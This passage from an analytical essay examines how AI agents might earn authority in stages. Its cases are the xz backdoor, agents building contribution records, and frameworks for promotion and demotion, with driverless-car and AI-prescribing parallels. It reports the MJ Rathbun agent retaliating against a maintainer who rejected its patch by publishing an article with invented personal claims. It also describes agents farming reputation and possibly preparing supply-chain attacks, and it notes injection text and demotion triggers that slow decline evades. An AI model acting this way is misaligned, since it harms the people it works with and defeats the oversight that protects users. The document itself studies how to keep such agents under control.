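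Xz has since gained a second maintainer. For other projects, Przymus and Durieux list closer vetting of new maintainers, shared governance for critical projects and more use of reproducible builds as safeguards. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the public code gets exactly the same package. Comparing the release package with one built from the public code would have revealed Tan's script, but not the disguised test files, which were in the public code too. Arch Linux and Haiku, two other operating systems, responded within days by building xz from the public code instead of the release package.

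Much of the new guidance remains voluntary. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) summarizes a government meeting on software security in July 2025, where participants stressed the need to know who develops the software they use. *Human-Certified Module Repositories* proposes replacing trust in single maintainers with review by several parties, a check of where the code came from, and public logs of who signed it. Developers at Fedora, another Linux distribution, discussed making contributors confirm logins with a second device, but according to the news site It's FOSS, this led only to a recommendation for people with wide access.

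Nobody has publicly established who controlled the Jia Tan account. The role of another account, Hans Jansen, is also uncertain. Its user contributed the feature that the backdoor later used, which Przymus and Durieux say may have been a genuine improvement. But in March 2024 someone using the same name pressed Debian to adopt version 5.6.1, which makes coincidence harder to believe.

### AI agents with references

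In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself Kai Gritun emailed the developer Nolan Lawson. The agent offered to work on the database software he maintains and cited at least six contributions that another project had accepted. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports that Lawson's employer, the security company Socket, sees such activity as preparation for future attacks. Socket sells protection against these attacks, and an agent that advertises its work is not necessarily planning one, but this agent did use its record on one project to seek access to another.

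People were inflating their records before this. In June 2024, the Open Source Security Foundation warned of accounts that commented on or approved already closed proposals. Gooding (2024) explains in *OpenSSF Warns of Reputation Farming Leveraging Closed GitHub Issues and PRs* that this makes an account look more important than it is. Maintainers can spot this activity by opening a few of the links, but six accepted contributions are harder to dismiss because the work may be good.

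Another agent put pressure on a maintainer. Using the account name MJ Rathbun, it proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. The proposal answered a request labeled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026), which projects generally use for easy tasks that help newcomers learn. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because matplotlib required that a human who understood the change be involved.

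The agent then published an article of about 1,100 words accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says the agent searched for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologized but continued to submit code to other projects.

The agent's anonymous operator later contacted Shambaugh and denied ordering or reading the article. In *The Operator Came Forward*, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without such an order, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. His evidence includes activity data in *Forensics and More Fallout*, which show that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the article eight hours into that period. The data fit an autonomous agent, but the operator could still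 have given it an instruction before or during that time.

The operator had also switched the agent between models from several companies, and the agent could edit the file that described its personality. A maintainer who looked up MJ Rathbun's past contributions would therefore have learned little about which model and instructions produced them. Shambaugh argues that reputation can't restrain an agent that its operator can edit, copy or abandon. He contrasts such an agent with the news site Ars Technica, which published invented quotes about the affair, then apologized because its readers knew whom to blame.

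One agent got patches accepted, and the other pressed a volunteer who had said no. These are the two kinds of work that got Tan promoted, though neither agent is known to have planned a backdoor.

Attackers may also take over an account whose record somebody else earned, and the account's history does not show who is using it now. In May 2026, what appeared to be an AI agent began handling bug reports, with erratic results, through a Fedora account with activity going back to at least 2016. Fedora reverted some of the resulting patches to its installer, according to Linuxiac's *Fedora Account Compromise Raises AI Agent Supply Chain Concerns*. A message in the owner's name said that someone had stolen the login details. *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026) reports that a Fedora developer doubted whether the later messages came from the owner either.

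### The price of a good record

A record of useful patches used to be expensive to build. Suppose a person spends ten hours a week on it for 28 months, about as long as Tan did before the attack, and their time is worth $50 an hour. The record costs about $60,000. If an AI agent can produce 500 acceptable patches at $2 each, its record costs $1,000. These prices are only illustrative, but at these prices an attacker could run 60 agents in 60 projects for the cost of one human attempt. If each agent had a 2% chance of getting release rights, and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 70%.

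A minimum waiting period helps less than it did, because the 60 agents can all wait at the same time. Because labor is cheap, the attacker can also abandon an account that arouses suspicion and start another. But attacking many projects carries a risk for the attacker, since a discovery in one project may expose accounts with similar habits in the others.

Maintainers can no longer identify agents by the poor quality of their work. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80% of the proposals he receives involve AI. He remembers early fixes as not worth accepting, but says that over the past year they have mostly come close to what is needed. This benefits his users, and a blanket ban would throw away useful work. But reviewing proposals hasn't become as easy as writing them. In RedMonk's *Somebody is always paying the token bill*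 (2026), Jason Brooks of the software company Red Hat says that persuading another person to accept code still takes plenty of effort, even if writing it takes almost none.

Przymus and Durieux suggest giving the tool credit for automated changes, so that the person who submits them gains no unearned credibility. This works for contributors who admit to using AI. To judge everyone else, maintainers need a kind of evidence that agents can't mass-produce.

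### Asking known people to vouch

One such form of evidence is a recommendation from someone the project already trusts. In February 2026, Hashimoto released a tool that blocks contributors until a trusted person vouches for them. He explains in *Vouch* that the effort of understanding a program used to keep out most unqualified people, and that AI has removed that barrier. The tool keeps a plain list of people the project has vouched for or denounced. It can automatically close proposals from anyone who hasn't been vouched for, and projects can adopt each other's lists. Hashimoto calls it experimental and uses it at Ghostty.

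Vouching supplies the outside reference that Tan lacked at the start. It would have helped little later, since Collin would presumably have vouched for Tan by June 2022. The tool also doesn't check people who already have commit rights. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, makes the same criticism of the wider move to restrict outsiders, including a new GitHub setting that limits who may propose changes. Such limits reduce the number of poor submissions, but Tan's releases came from an account the project already trusted.

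Shared lists can make the problem worse. Suppose each of ten projects has a 90% chance of rejecting a particular attacker. If their decisions are independent and a project accepts anyone on any of the ten lists, the attacker has a 65% chance of getting in. A project can reduce this risk by requiring two vouches from people who don't work together, or by withdrawing the right to vouch from anyone who vouched for an attacker. The second rule gives the person vouching something to lose, which matters more when the candidate is an agent with nothing at stake.

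*PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes maintainers who have stopped accepting code from outsiders and have their own agents write the changes instead. The maintainers know who runs these agents and can restrict their access. Strangers, including honest newcomers, can no longer earn commit rights by submitting patches, so a project that needs a second maintainer will have to find one some other way.

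## Writing the rules for promotion and demotion

The shop should write its promotion rule before it collects the record, because a manager who has already seen 20,000 clean refunds will be tempted to set the requirement at 20,000. The rule should also name the powers that an agent can't earn with any record, since Jia Tan's record looked excellent until the attack. Companies, researchers and industry groups published many promotion rules for AI agents in 2026, but they have reported very little evidence from working agents.

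### What each level permits

*The Agentic Trust Framework* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) names its four levels after jobs. An Intern may only read data and report. A Junior proposes actions that a person must approve. A Senior acts within limits, on customer refunds for example, and tells somebody afterward. A Principal runs a whole area and escalates only unusual cases. The titles are easy to explain, but the experiment with the "AI employee" label is a reason to use plain numbers instead.

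*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon Web Services, describes a similar pattern. A new agent starts on probation, where it can read but not change anything. At the next tier it can write data, but high-risk actions need human approval. A trusted agent can carry out and modify operations while staff review anomalies, and an autonomous agent has full access and is audited only afterward. Software outside the agent enforces the tier and hides blocked tools from the agent.

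In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, Reavis (2026) also insists that software enforce the rules, because a written policy achieves nothing if the agent still has access. Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, sketches six levels of autonomy as a basis for discussion. In the middle of the scale, an agent might approve expenses up to $1,000 and refer larger ones. He thinks the top level, where an agent sets its own goals, is unsuitable for any company today.

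### One level for the agent or one for each skill

AWS and the Cloud Security Alliance assign a single level of authority to the whole agent. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) assigns a separate level to each skill, and *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, assigns one to each class of task. Reavis leaves open whether a level should cover the whole agent or only part of its work.

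Separate levels for each skill suit the shop better, for the same reason that a trainee surgeon may be allowed to operate unsupervised on hernias but not on bowels. However, each skill then needs its own record, and rare tasks may never provide enough cases. Misconduct in one task should count against the agent in all of them. An agent that falsifies a log entry about a lost parcel should also lose its authority over damaged goods.

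### The evidence that opens the next level

Under the Cloud Security Alliance's rules, an agent spends at least two weeks as an Intern, four as a Junior and eight as a Senior. It needs more than 95% accuracy to become a Senior and more than 99% to become a Principal. It must also pass security checks, show business value and have no critical incidents. These thresholds are too low for payments, because an agent that decides 200 refunds a day with 95% accuracy gets ten of them wrong. The rules also set no minimum number of cases, so a Junior could make 40 decisions or 40,000 in its four weeks.

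AWS calculates a score from 0 to 100 over the last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of it, safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each, and efficiency for 15%. Fifty actions are very few, since an agent that fails 5.8% of the time would complete 50 without a failure one time in 20. Because the score is a weighted average, an agent can also reach the 96 needed for the top tier with only 84% accuracy if its other four scores are perfect. To prevent this, a shop should set a separate minimum for accuracy, as AWS does for safety.

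Weber and Taneja give the most explicit formula. They divide an agent's outputs for one skill into successive windows of equal size and measure the correction rate, the share of outputs that a person had to correct. The agent moves up if:

(rate now < rate three windows ago) and (rate now ≤ limit) and (quality score passes) and (a person has recorded approval)

The quality condition requires a set share of outputs to reach an acceptable score, and it applies only where the organization has a validated way of scoring them. Demotion is automatic if the correction rate rises above another limit or the cases become too unfamiliar. To regain the level, the agent must meet all the conditions again, including getting a new approval.

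The formula requires the correction rate to fall, so it would never promote an agent that needed no corrections three windows ago and can't improve on zero. If each window has 100 outputs, an agent that steadily needs corrections in 2% of cases will also look better in the latest window than in the earlier one about 40% of the time, purely by luck. It would be more sensible to require that the rate has not clearly risen. Weber and Taneja also recommend planting errors to make sure that reviewers are still checking.

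Weber and Taneja's pilot is very weak evidence for the scheme. It used 40 to 60 prompts for each comparison, all from one collection of professional material, and one AI model judged the answers of another. The average quality score rose from 0.72 to 0.96 after the system had learned an expert's methods. It fell to 0.93 when the topics changed, and a different way of generating answers brought it back to 0.96. Weber and Taneja report no significance tests, and they did not test whether the promotion formula picks agents that later do well.

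### Who signs

The Cloud Security Alliance requires a technical owner and a business owner to approve every promotion. The security team must also approve promotions to Senior, and a risk committee must approve promotions to Principal. Reavis would also involve more senior people at higher levels and review the riskiest agents weekly instead of yearly.

The alliance's own rules are still developing. The alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), which builds on them, came out in June for open peer review. The CSAI Foundation, a nonprofit that the alliance launched, says Josh Woodruff has agreed to transfer stewardship of the framework to the foundation. Woodruff's company sells help with adopting the framework.

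Outsiders can also limit what a promotion achieves. Su points out that a bank may demand a human signature whatever level the agent has reached, so in practice an agent can do only what both its principal and the outsiders allow.

### What triggers demotion

Most of the schemes promote agents slowly and demote them quickly. AWS requires a score five points above a tier's minimum to enter it, but demotes the agent only at the minimum, so small fluctuations don't move it up and down. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a set of rules for teams that work with AI, lets any team member demote an agent without formal approval. In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for agents that repair computer networks, a pattern of human overrides triggers a review and possibly a demotion.

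Fast triggers can demote an agent that has done nothing wrong. AWS demotes an agent when it detects an injection, which is text written to slip unauthorized instructions to the agent. A prankster might therefore lower the refund agent's limit by pasting a well-known injection phrase into a complaint. The shop should treat an injection as grounds for demotion only if the agent obeys it.

Slow decline is harder to handle. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, tested a rule that reacts only to sudden drops. It calculates a readiness score from estimates of trust, stability and risk:

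readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

Readiness determines which of six levels an agent deserves. To rise one level, the agent needs three consecutive readiness scores at least 0.05 above the top of its current level. It loses authority only if readiness falls by more than 0.10 in a single step.

Suppose an agent's readiness starts at 0.60, which corresponds to level 3, and falls by 0.03 in each of ten steps to 0.30, which corresponds to level 1. The agent keeps level 3 because the rule compares each score only with the previous one, and no single drop is close to 0.10.

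Shihab and colleagues simulated 100 runs in which readiness fell by about 0.31 in total, either at once or gradually. They compared the rule with a symmetric one, which demotes an agent after three consecutive scores clearly below its level. The table shows how long each rule left the agent with more authority than its readiness justified, during the 20 steps before recovery began.

| Decline spread over | Runs in which the sudden-drop rule demoted the agent | Steps with too much authority, sudden-drop rule | Steps with too much authority, symmetric rule |
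|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 100 of 100 | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| 5 steps | 4 of 100 | 18.9 | 10.1 |
| 10 steps | 0 of 100 | 18.2 | 10.3 |
| 20 steps | 0 of 100 | 15.9 | 9.9 |

The obvious remedy is to use both triggers, which Shihab and colleagues suggest but did not test. Their simulation also involved no real agent, but the flaw follows from the rule itself, so it doesn't depend on how realistic the simulation was. If a refund agent's failure rate started at 0.1% and rose by 0.02 percentage points a week, it would reach 1% after 45 weeks without ever triggering a rule that requires a weekly jump of 0.1 points.

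Demotion also needs evidence separate from the results that earned the promotion. *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?* (2026), a paper on AI agents that search for trading strategies, counts performance only after the result that triggered the promotion. Otherwise the earlier good results would hide a poor start in the new role.

### After an update

Shajari proposes continuous authorization in place of a rank that the agent keeps. The principal sets a limit on the agent's permissions, and software records which evidence supports each permission within that limit. When the model, the setup or the surroundings change, the software checks which evidence still applies and recalculates the permissions, upward or downward. For example, an agent might lose permission to trade alone but keep permission to recommend trades.

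Shajari describes three ways an organization can respond to an update, which it can combine. It can restrict the agent to a sandbox, to recommendations or to approved actions until new tests are complete. It can keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies. Or it can keep the earlier authority if the old tests explicitly covered this kind of change. Few tests of today's models could support conclusions about how the next version will behave. Shajari tried the system only in simulated trading.

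AWS tests every change to an agent's instructions, configuration or tools before release, and blocks the change if the agent makes even one unauthorized tool call in a hostile test case. If safety later falls too low, its system narrows the agent's permissions and restores the last stable version. *Soei* would also demote a coding agent automatically when a model upgrade makes its results worse.

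### Limits that follow the task

On a rival view, authority should depend on the task, mainly on how easily people can check and undo the work. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how ExxonMobil does this. Reviewers first establish what a system can do, which sets the highest level of authority they may consider. If the risk is unacceptable at that level, they move down until it is acceptable. If it is unacceptable even at the lowest level, the company doesn't use the system in that form.

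One ExxonMobil system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could work without step-by-step supervision, but a badly managed repair can corrupt other data, so a person approves the consequential steps. Another system helps engineers with about 20,000 field reports a year. It is only allowed to give advice, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

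*Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) applies the same idea to dispatching in mines. Its agents act alone only on reversible steps that people have authorized in advance. In the prototype, this limit depends on a configuration setting, and the separate layer of safety rules exists only as a design.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. It shows how the user of an agent whose model, tools and assignment stay the same could be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A very capable agent can ask before every step, and a simple one can do routine calculations unsupervised.

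Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates. A developer would give an independent body a working agent and evidence that it never acts above a certain level of autonomy. The body would run its own tests, then certify that level as the maximum for that combination of model, instructions, tools and environment. Changing any of these could invalidate the certificate, though renewal after a minor change could be quick. The shop could learn from a certificate how much the agent involves its user, but not whether its refund decisions are right. They also warn that an agent that needs only a simple approval may be about as risky as one that needs none.

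The greatest strength of task-based limits is that they work on the first day and against an opportunist, whose record may be spotless. But they give a careless agent the same authority as a careful one. The people who set them can also overestimate how well the agent's work will be checked. For example, Zheng and colleagues rely on engineers to catch bad advice about wells, yet say nobody can verify that advice against an independent source.

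### How the two approaches combine

The task can set a ceiling, and the record can decide how close to it the agent gets:

authority = the lowest of (task ceiling, level earned, what outsiders allow)

Bara's rules work this way. The table shows the part that applies to well-defined tasks whose results are easy to check.

| Agent's record on this task | Mistakes do little harm | Moderate harm | Serious harm |
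|---|---|---|---|
| Long and good | Works alone, with audits | Staff check samples | Staff review everything |
| Good but shorter | Staff check samples | Staff review everything | Staff review everything |
| None | Assists a person | Assists a person | No AI |

Bara rules out AI for tasks where the results are hard to check and mistakes do serious harm, however good the AI's record is. Closing customers' accounts is probably one of these tasks. Successive promotions take at least three, five and then eight work cycles. Bara hasn't tested the system in real teams and describes the thresholds as reasoned estimates.

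### A complete rule for the refund agent

The rule below covers claims for lost parcels, and the shop would apply it separately to damaged goods. It assumes 200 claims a day, each for between $50 and $500.

| Level | Agent pays alone | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to $50 | Decide every larger claim without seeing the agent's draft decision |
| 2 | Up to $200 | Check every refund above $50 the same day, and still decide claims above $200 themselves |
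| 3 | Up to $500 | Check a random quarter of refunds above $50 |

At every level, the payment software sends money only to the card used for the purchase. Once refunds above $50 for one product reach a total of $2,000 in a day, it holds further refunds of that kind until a clerk has looked at them.

- **From level 1 to 2:** The agent drafts decisions on 28,000 claims between $50 and $500, including at least 500 that staff suspect are fraudulent. Staff find at most two failures, and the agent commits no misconduct in staged cases.
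- **From level 2 to 3:** The count restarts. The agent makes 8,000 payments above $50 over at least eight weeks, with at most four failures.
- **Sign-off:** The agent's named owner and the head of payments both sign. The vendor may supply evidence but has no vote. Each increase lapses after six months unless both sign again.
- **Immediate demotion:** A false log entry or an attempt to get around a limit returns the agent to level 1 for every kind of refund. Three failures within 200 checked refunds cost it one level. Any clerk may lower the level, but only the two signatories may restore it.
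- **Slow decline:** Four failures in the last 4,000 checked refunds cost the agent one level, however gradually they appeared.
- **Weak checking:** If clerks catch fewer than 80% of planted errors, the agent drops one level until they do better.
- **Updates:** A new model version starts at level 1. After any change to the instructions, the agent must pass a fixed set of test complaints before it handles real ones.
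- **Never on record alone:** The agent may not close accounts, send refunds to a different card or bank account, change its own instructions, limits or log, handle complaints about itself, or approve another agent's promotion.

The figure of 28,000 claims comes from costs. If a clerk's check costs about $1, the shop can accept an average loss of 50 cents per claim and still save money. The product cap usually limits the loss from one repeated mistake to $2,000, so the failure rate must be below 1 in 4,000. Showing this takes about 25,000 claims with at most two recorded failures, or 28,000 if clerks catch 90% of failures, which is 20 weeks of work. The test is strict, since an agent that fails once in 8,000 claims would pass only about 39% of the time. A shop that finds this too demanding should openly accept a higher loss before the trial begins.

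The requirement for level 3 is mainly a check on whether the agent behaves differently now that its decisions move money. An agent that still fails once in 4,000 cases would pass about 96% of the time. The slow-decline trigger would wrongly demote such an agent in about 1% of separate batches of 4,000 checked refunds. If the failure rate rose to 1 in 500, the trigger would fire in about 93% of batches. Staff check about 50 refunds a day at level 3, so a full batch takes 80 days, and the shop therefore also needs the payment caps.

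To avoid a standstill after every update, the contract should let the shop keep the old version for six months. The old version can keep working at its level while the new one drafts decisions on copies of the same claims. If each old case counts as a tenth of a case, the new version needs another 25,200 claims, or 18 weeks. If a comparison of the two versions justifies counting each old case as half a case, the new version needs ten weeks. If the vendor replaces the model without notice, the limit should fall to $50 the same day.

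### When the business depends on the agent

Changing the limit back to $50 takes a minute, but somebody then has to decide the larger claims. Suppose the shop has cut its staff since the promotion, and the remaining clerks can decide only 80 of the 200 claims a day. The backlog grows by 840 claims a week. An agent that fails once in 500 claims makes 0.4 mistakes a day, which costs at most $200. Keeping the higher limit may be better this week than making hundreds of customers wait, but the losses will grow if fraudsters have found a story that fools the agent.

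Bara observes that organizations under pressure tend to keep delegating more. People also lose the skills needed to take the work back. In one invented example, a programmer hasn't written a certain kind of test from scratch in three months. Bara's remedy is to schedule some work without AI. The shop could give clerks a random tenth of the large claims to decide alone, which would keep them in practice and provide answers to compare with the agent's.

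However, practice on 20 claims a day doesn't give the shop enough staff to handle 200. The shop could train people from other departments to help, and lower the limit to $50 for one day every three months to test the arrangement. It could also keep a second vendor's agent in a permanent trial, so that it has a replacement with its own track record. Restoring the previous version, as AWS does, helps if an update caused the failures, but not if customers have learned to deceive both versions.

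Whoever decides on a promotion should count the cost of these reserves. If the $500 limit saves money only when the shop lets all its trained clerks go, the shop should leave the limit at $50.

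## Two fields that already promote AI in stages: driverless cars and prescribing

The shop writes its own promotion rule and bears most of the losses. But when mistakes could injure strangers, a government usually decides how much authority an AI system gets. California permits driverless cars in stages, and Utah has begun to do the same with AI that prescribes medicine.

### Three permits for a driverless car

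A company that wants to run driverless cars in California needs a series of permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). It must test its cars first with a safety driver who can take over, then with nobody at the wheel, before it can apply for deployment, which opens the cars to the public. The latest rules, adopted in April 2026, require 50,000 miles of testing at each of the first two stages, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Truck companies may drive up to 400,000 of the total million miles outside the state, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. Every company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. A robotaxi company must separately satisfy the California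 Public Utilities Commission, whose requirements the new rules leave unchanged (Covington, 2026).

The mileage alone is weak evidence of safety. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who studied the robotaxi company Waymo, estimated that human drivers in the cities where it operates have a rate of 2.8 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, a car has an 87% chance of driving 50,000 miles without such a crash, and a car five times as dangerous still has a 50% chance. By the zero-failure formula, a company would need about 1.1 million miles without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that its cars have a lower rate than human drivers. The 50,000 miles are therefore an entry requirement, like a pilot's flight hours, and most of the evidence has to come from the safety case.

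### Waymo's record

Waymo's cars had driven 7.1 million miles without a human driver by October 2023. The total reached 170.7 million by December 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and 271.3 million by June 2026, according to Waymo. The cars drove more than a third of those miles in the first half of 2026.

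A peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92% fewer with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists than human drivers in the same areas. The human rates come from police-reported crashes and state estimates of miles driven.

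Other researchers have reached similar results. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile (reported by Streetsblog USA, July 2026). A comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer injury claims, and 90% fewer when the human drivers had recent cars with modern safety features. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the kinds of crashes that driverless and human-driven cars have, so it doesn't need mileage estimates. This method can't show which crash more often, but its results are consistent with the large reductions at intersections.

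Comparisons based on police reports are imperfect because drivers don't report every crash and police forces record crashes differently. The insurance claims don't depend on police reports, so these problems are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Deaths are too rare for a similar comparison, because 56.7 million miles would produce only about 0.6 deaths at the national rate. Waymo has now driven almost all of the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, which assumes no deaths and unchanged software. But Waymo has changed its software many times, and in January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and killed a person in one of the others. That death is weak evidence about Waymo's driving, but somebody has to decide whether to count it in the calculation.

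### How Cruise lost its permits

Waymo's main rival was Cruise, owned by General Motors. In August 2023, the Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misread the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

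The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing on October 24. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. According to the DMV, Cruise first showed officials a video that ended before the car dragged the woman, and they learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown them the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that employees had tried to play the full video, that connection problems may have kept officials from seeing it clearly, and that the employees did not mention the dragging.

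Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so the DMV had formally sent it back to the first stage. The company stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to correct the software, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024, it agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator and $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. Cruise had resumed only supervised driving when General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis that December.

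Cruise could correct the software within weeks, but regaining the regulators' trust was harder. Regulators learn about most incidents from the company itself, so a company that leaves out the worst part of one crash casts doubt on its other reports. By then Cruise's cars had driven millions of miles without a driver, far more than the 2026 rules require, but that record didn't settle the doubt.

The 2026 rules give the DMV more options short of suspending a permit. It can limit a company's fleet size, its locations, its speed or the weather in which its cars drive. Police can also issue a formal notice to the company when one of its driverless cars commits a traffic violation, which creates a record that doesn't come from the company.

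### Software updates and new cities

In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 cars because their software could let them drive past stopped school buses. In this kind of recall, the company updates the software and the cars can then return to service. Austin's school district had counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, including five after Waymo said it had changed the software to prevent them.

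None of those 19 passes caused an injury, so they don't appear in any comparison of injury crashes. A regulator who looked only at crashes would have missed a fault that could kill a child. The recall didn't send Waymo back to supervised testing or restart its count of miles. Waymo publishes one running total across all versions of its software, so the record is tied to the product name and hides the effect of updates. Combining versions does less harm with crashes than with refunds because Waymo adds roughly four million miles a week. At the human rate, that would mean 11 vehicles in injury crashes every week, so a version that drove as badly as people do would soon stand out, but a slight decline in how it handled school buses would not.

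A driverless car's record in one city may not apply in a new one. A California deployment permit covers only approved areas and conditions, and in November 2025 the DMV approved a much larger area for Waymo that extends to Sacramento and San Diego. The permit doesn't apply in other states, and Texas didn't require a comparable one when Waymo opened in Austin that year.

The Insurance Institute's study suggests that results vary by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% below in Los Angeles, but only 35% below in San Francisco. Its crash rate relative to local drivers was 2.7 times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Differences in police reporting may explain part of the gap.

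Local evidence on common failures builds up quickly. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta. If human drivers there also have 2.8 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles, they would have had about 24 over that distance, and cars that are 80% safer would have had about five. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so Atlanta can already judge Waymo's injury record from local data.

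### Utah's two prescribing pilots

Utah lets companies test AI in ways that state law would normally forbid. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signs contracts under which regulators agree not to enforce certain rules for a limited time. Two of these contracts let an AI system authorize prescriptions.

The first, with the company Doctronic, took effect around the start of 2026 and covers only renewals. Patients prove their identity and photograph the old label or bottle. The AI checks the prescription against a national database, asks about side effects and other medicines, and then either renews the prescription for up to 90 days or refers the case to a physician. It can't renew controlled drugs.

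The second pilot began in October 2026. Nolla Health's AI writes first prescriptions for adults with mild to moderate acne, based on a questionnaire and a face scan. It may choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Anyone who needs another kind of medicine sees one of the company's clinicians, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

The table compares the two. Its sources are the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) and, for the stages that Nolla announced, ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

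| | Renewals (Doctronic) | Acne (Nolla Health) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians approve each prescription first | First 250 patients | First 100 patients, with two physicians for each |
| Physicians review every case afterward | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly |
| Physicians review a sample | 5–10% a month | 10% a month, plus every side effect or referral |
| Conditions for moving on | Measures listed, but no pass marks | 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, written state approval |
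| Medicines | 191 | A short list of topical treatments |

Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, which would bring the total to about 600. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so sampling can't begin before the last days of December 2026.

Nolla's conditions are better designed, because Doctronic's contract doesn't set in advance how much disagreement with physicians would be too much. But requiring 95% agreement is an imprecise test in a group of 100. An AI with a true agreement rate of 90% would pass by luck about 6% of the time, and one with a true rate of exactly 95% would fail about 38% of the time.

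### What 500 patients can show

If an AI treats a group of patients without a serious error, the zero-failure formula gives these limits at 95% confidence.

| Patients without a serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Errors that rate would mean among 10,000 later patients |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |

Nolla's first 100 patients provide less evidence about its AI than the table suggests, because two physicians approve every prescription in that stage. An absence of serious adverse events therefore reflects their judgment as well as the AI's. Only the second stage tests the AI prescribing alone, and its roughly 500 patients support an upper limit of about 0.6% on the rate of serious adverse events. Nolla also tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those tests can measure how often the AI's advice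 matches a physician's, but not how patients fare when treated on that advice.

A serious error rate of 0.6% would be unacceptable for most medicines. The acne pilot is still reasonable because the short list limits what an error can do. A patient who gets the wrong cream will probably have irritated skin or wait longer for one that works. Like the spending cap in the shop's payment software, the list protects patients whatever the AI's record. But it can't prevent a delay in diagnosis if the AI mistakes another disease for acne, even though the cream itself may be harmless.

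Doctronic's list gives much less protection. It includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots, and flecainide, which controls the heart's rhythm. The main safeguard is that a physician has already chosen the drug and the dose. But a dose that was right last year can become dangerous if the patient's kidney function declines, and a patient who is wrongly denied a blood thinner may have a stroke.

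The patient counts also combine very different medicines. The first phase covers 250 patients, little more than one for each drug on the list. Suppose one patient in 25 renews a blood thinner. After all 1,250 patients, physicians would have reviewed 50 such renewals. Even if none contained an error, that would support only an upper limit of about 6% on the error rate. Doctronic should have to complete a separate count for each group of high-risk drugs, as the shop would for lost parcels and damaged goods.

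Sampling in the last phase won't fill this gap quickly. If the AI makes two serious errors among 1,000 renewals in a month, a random 10% sample has only a 19% chance of including at least one of them.

### Early results and physicians' objections

About three months after the renewal pilot began, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The pilot was still in its first phase, and neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk in cases where its AI and physicians disagreed as ranging from none to "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers had found possible ways to manipulate the system, but the office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. It did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot helped patients.

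On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The pilot continued, and physicians were still wary in July, when the Associated Press published *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The federal Food and Drug Administration had signaled that it didn't plan to intervene. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026), published in the medical journal JAMA, examines the agency's role and the range of drugs involved, which includes corticosteroids and antidepressants.

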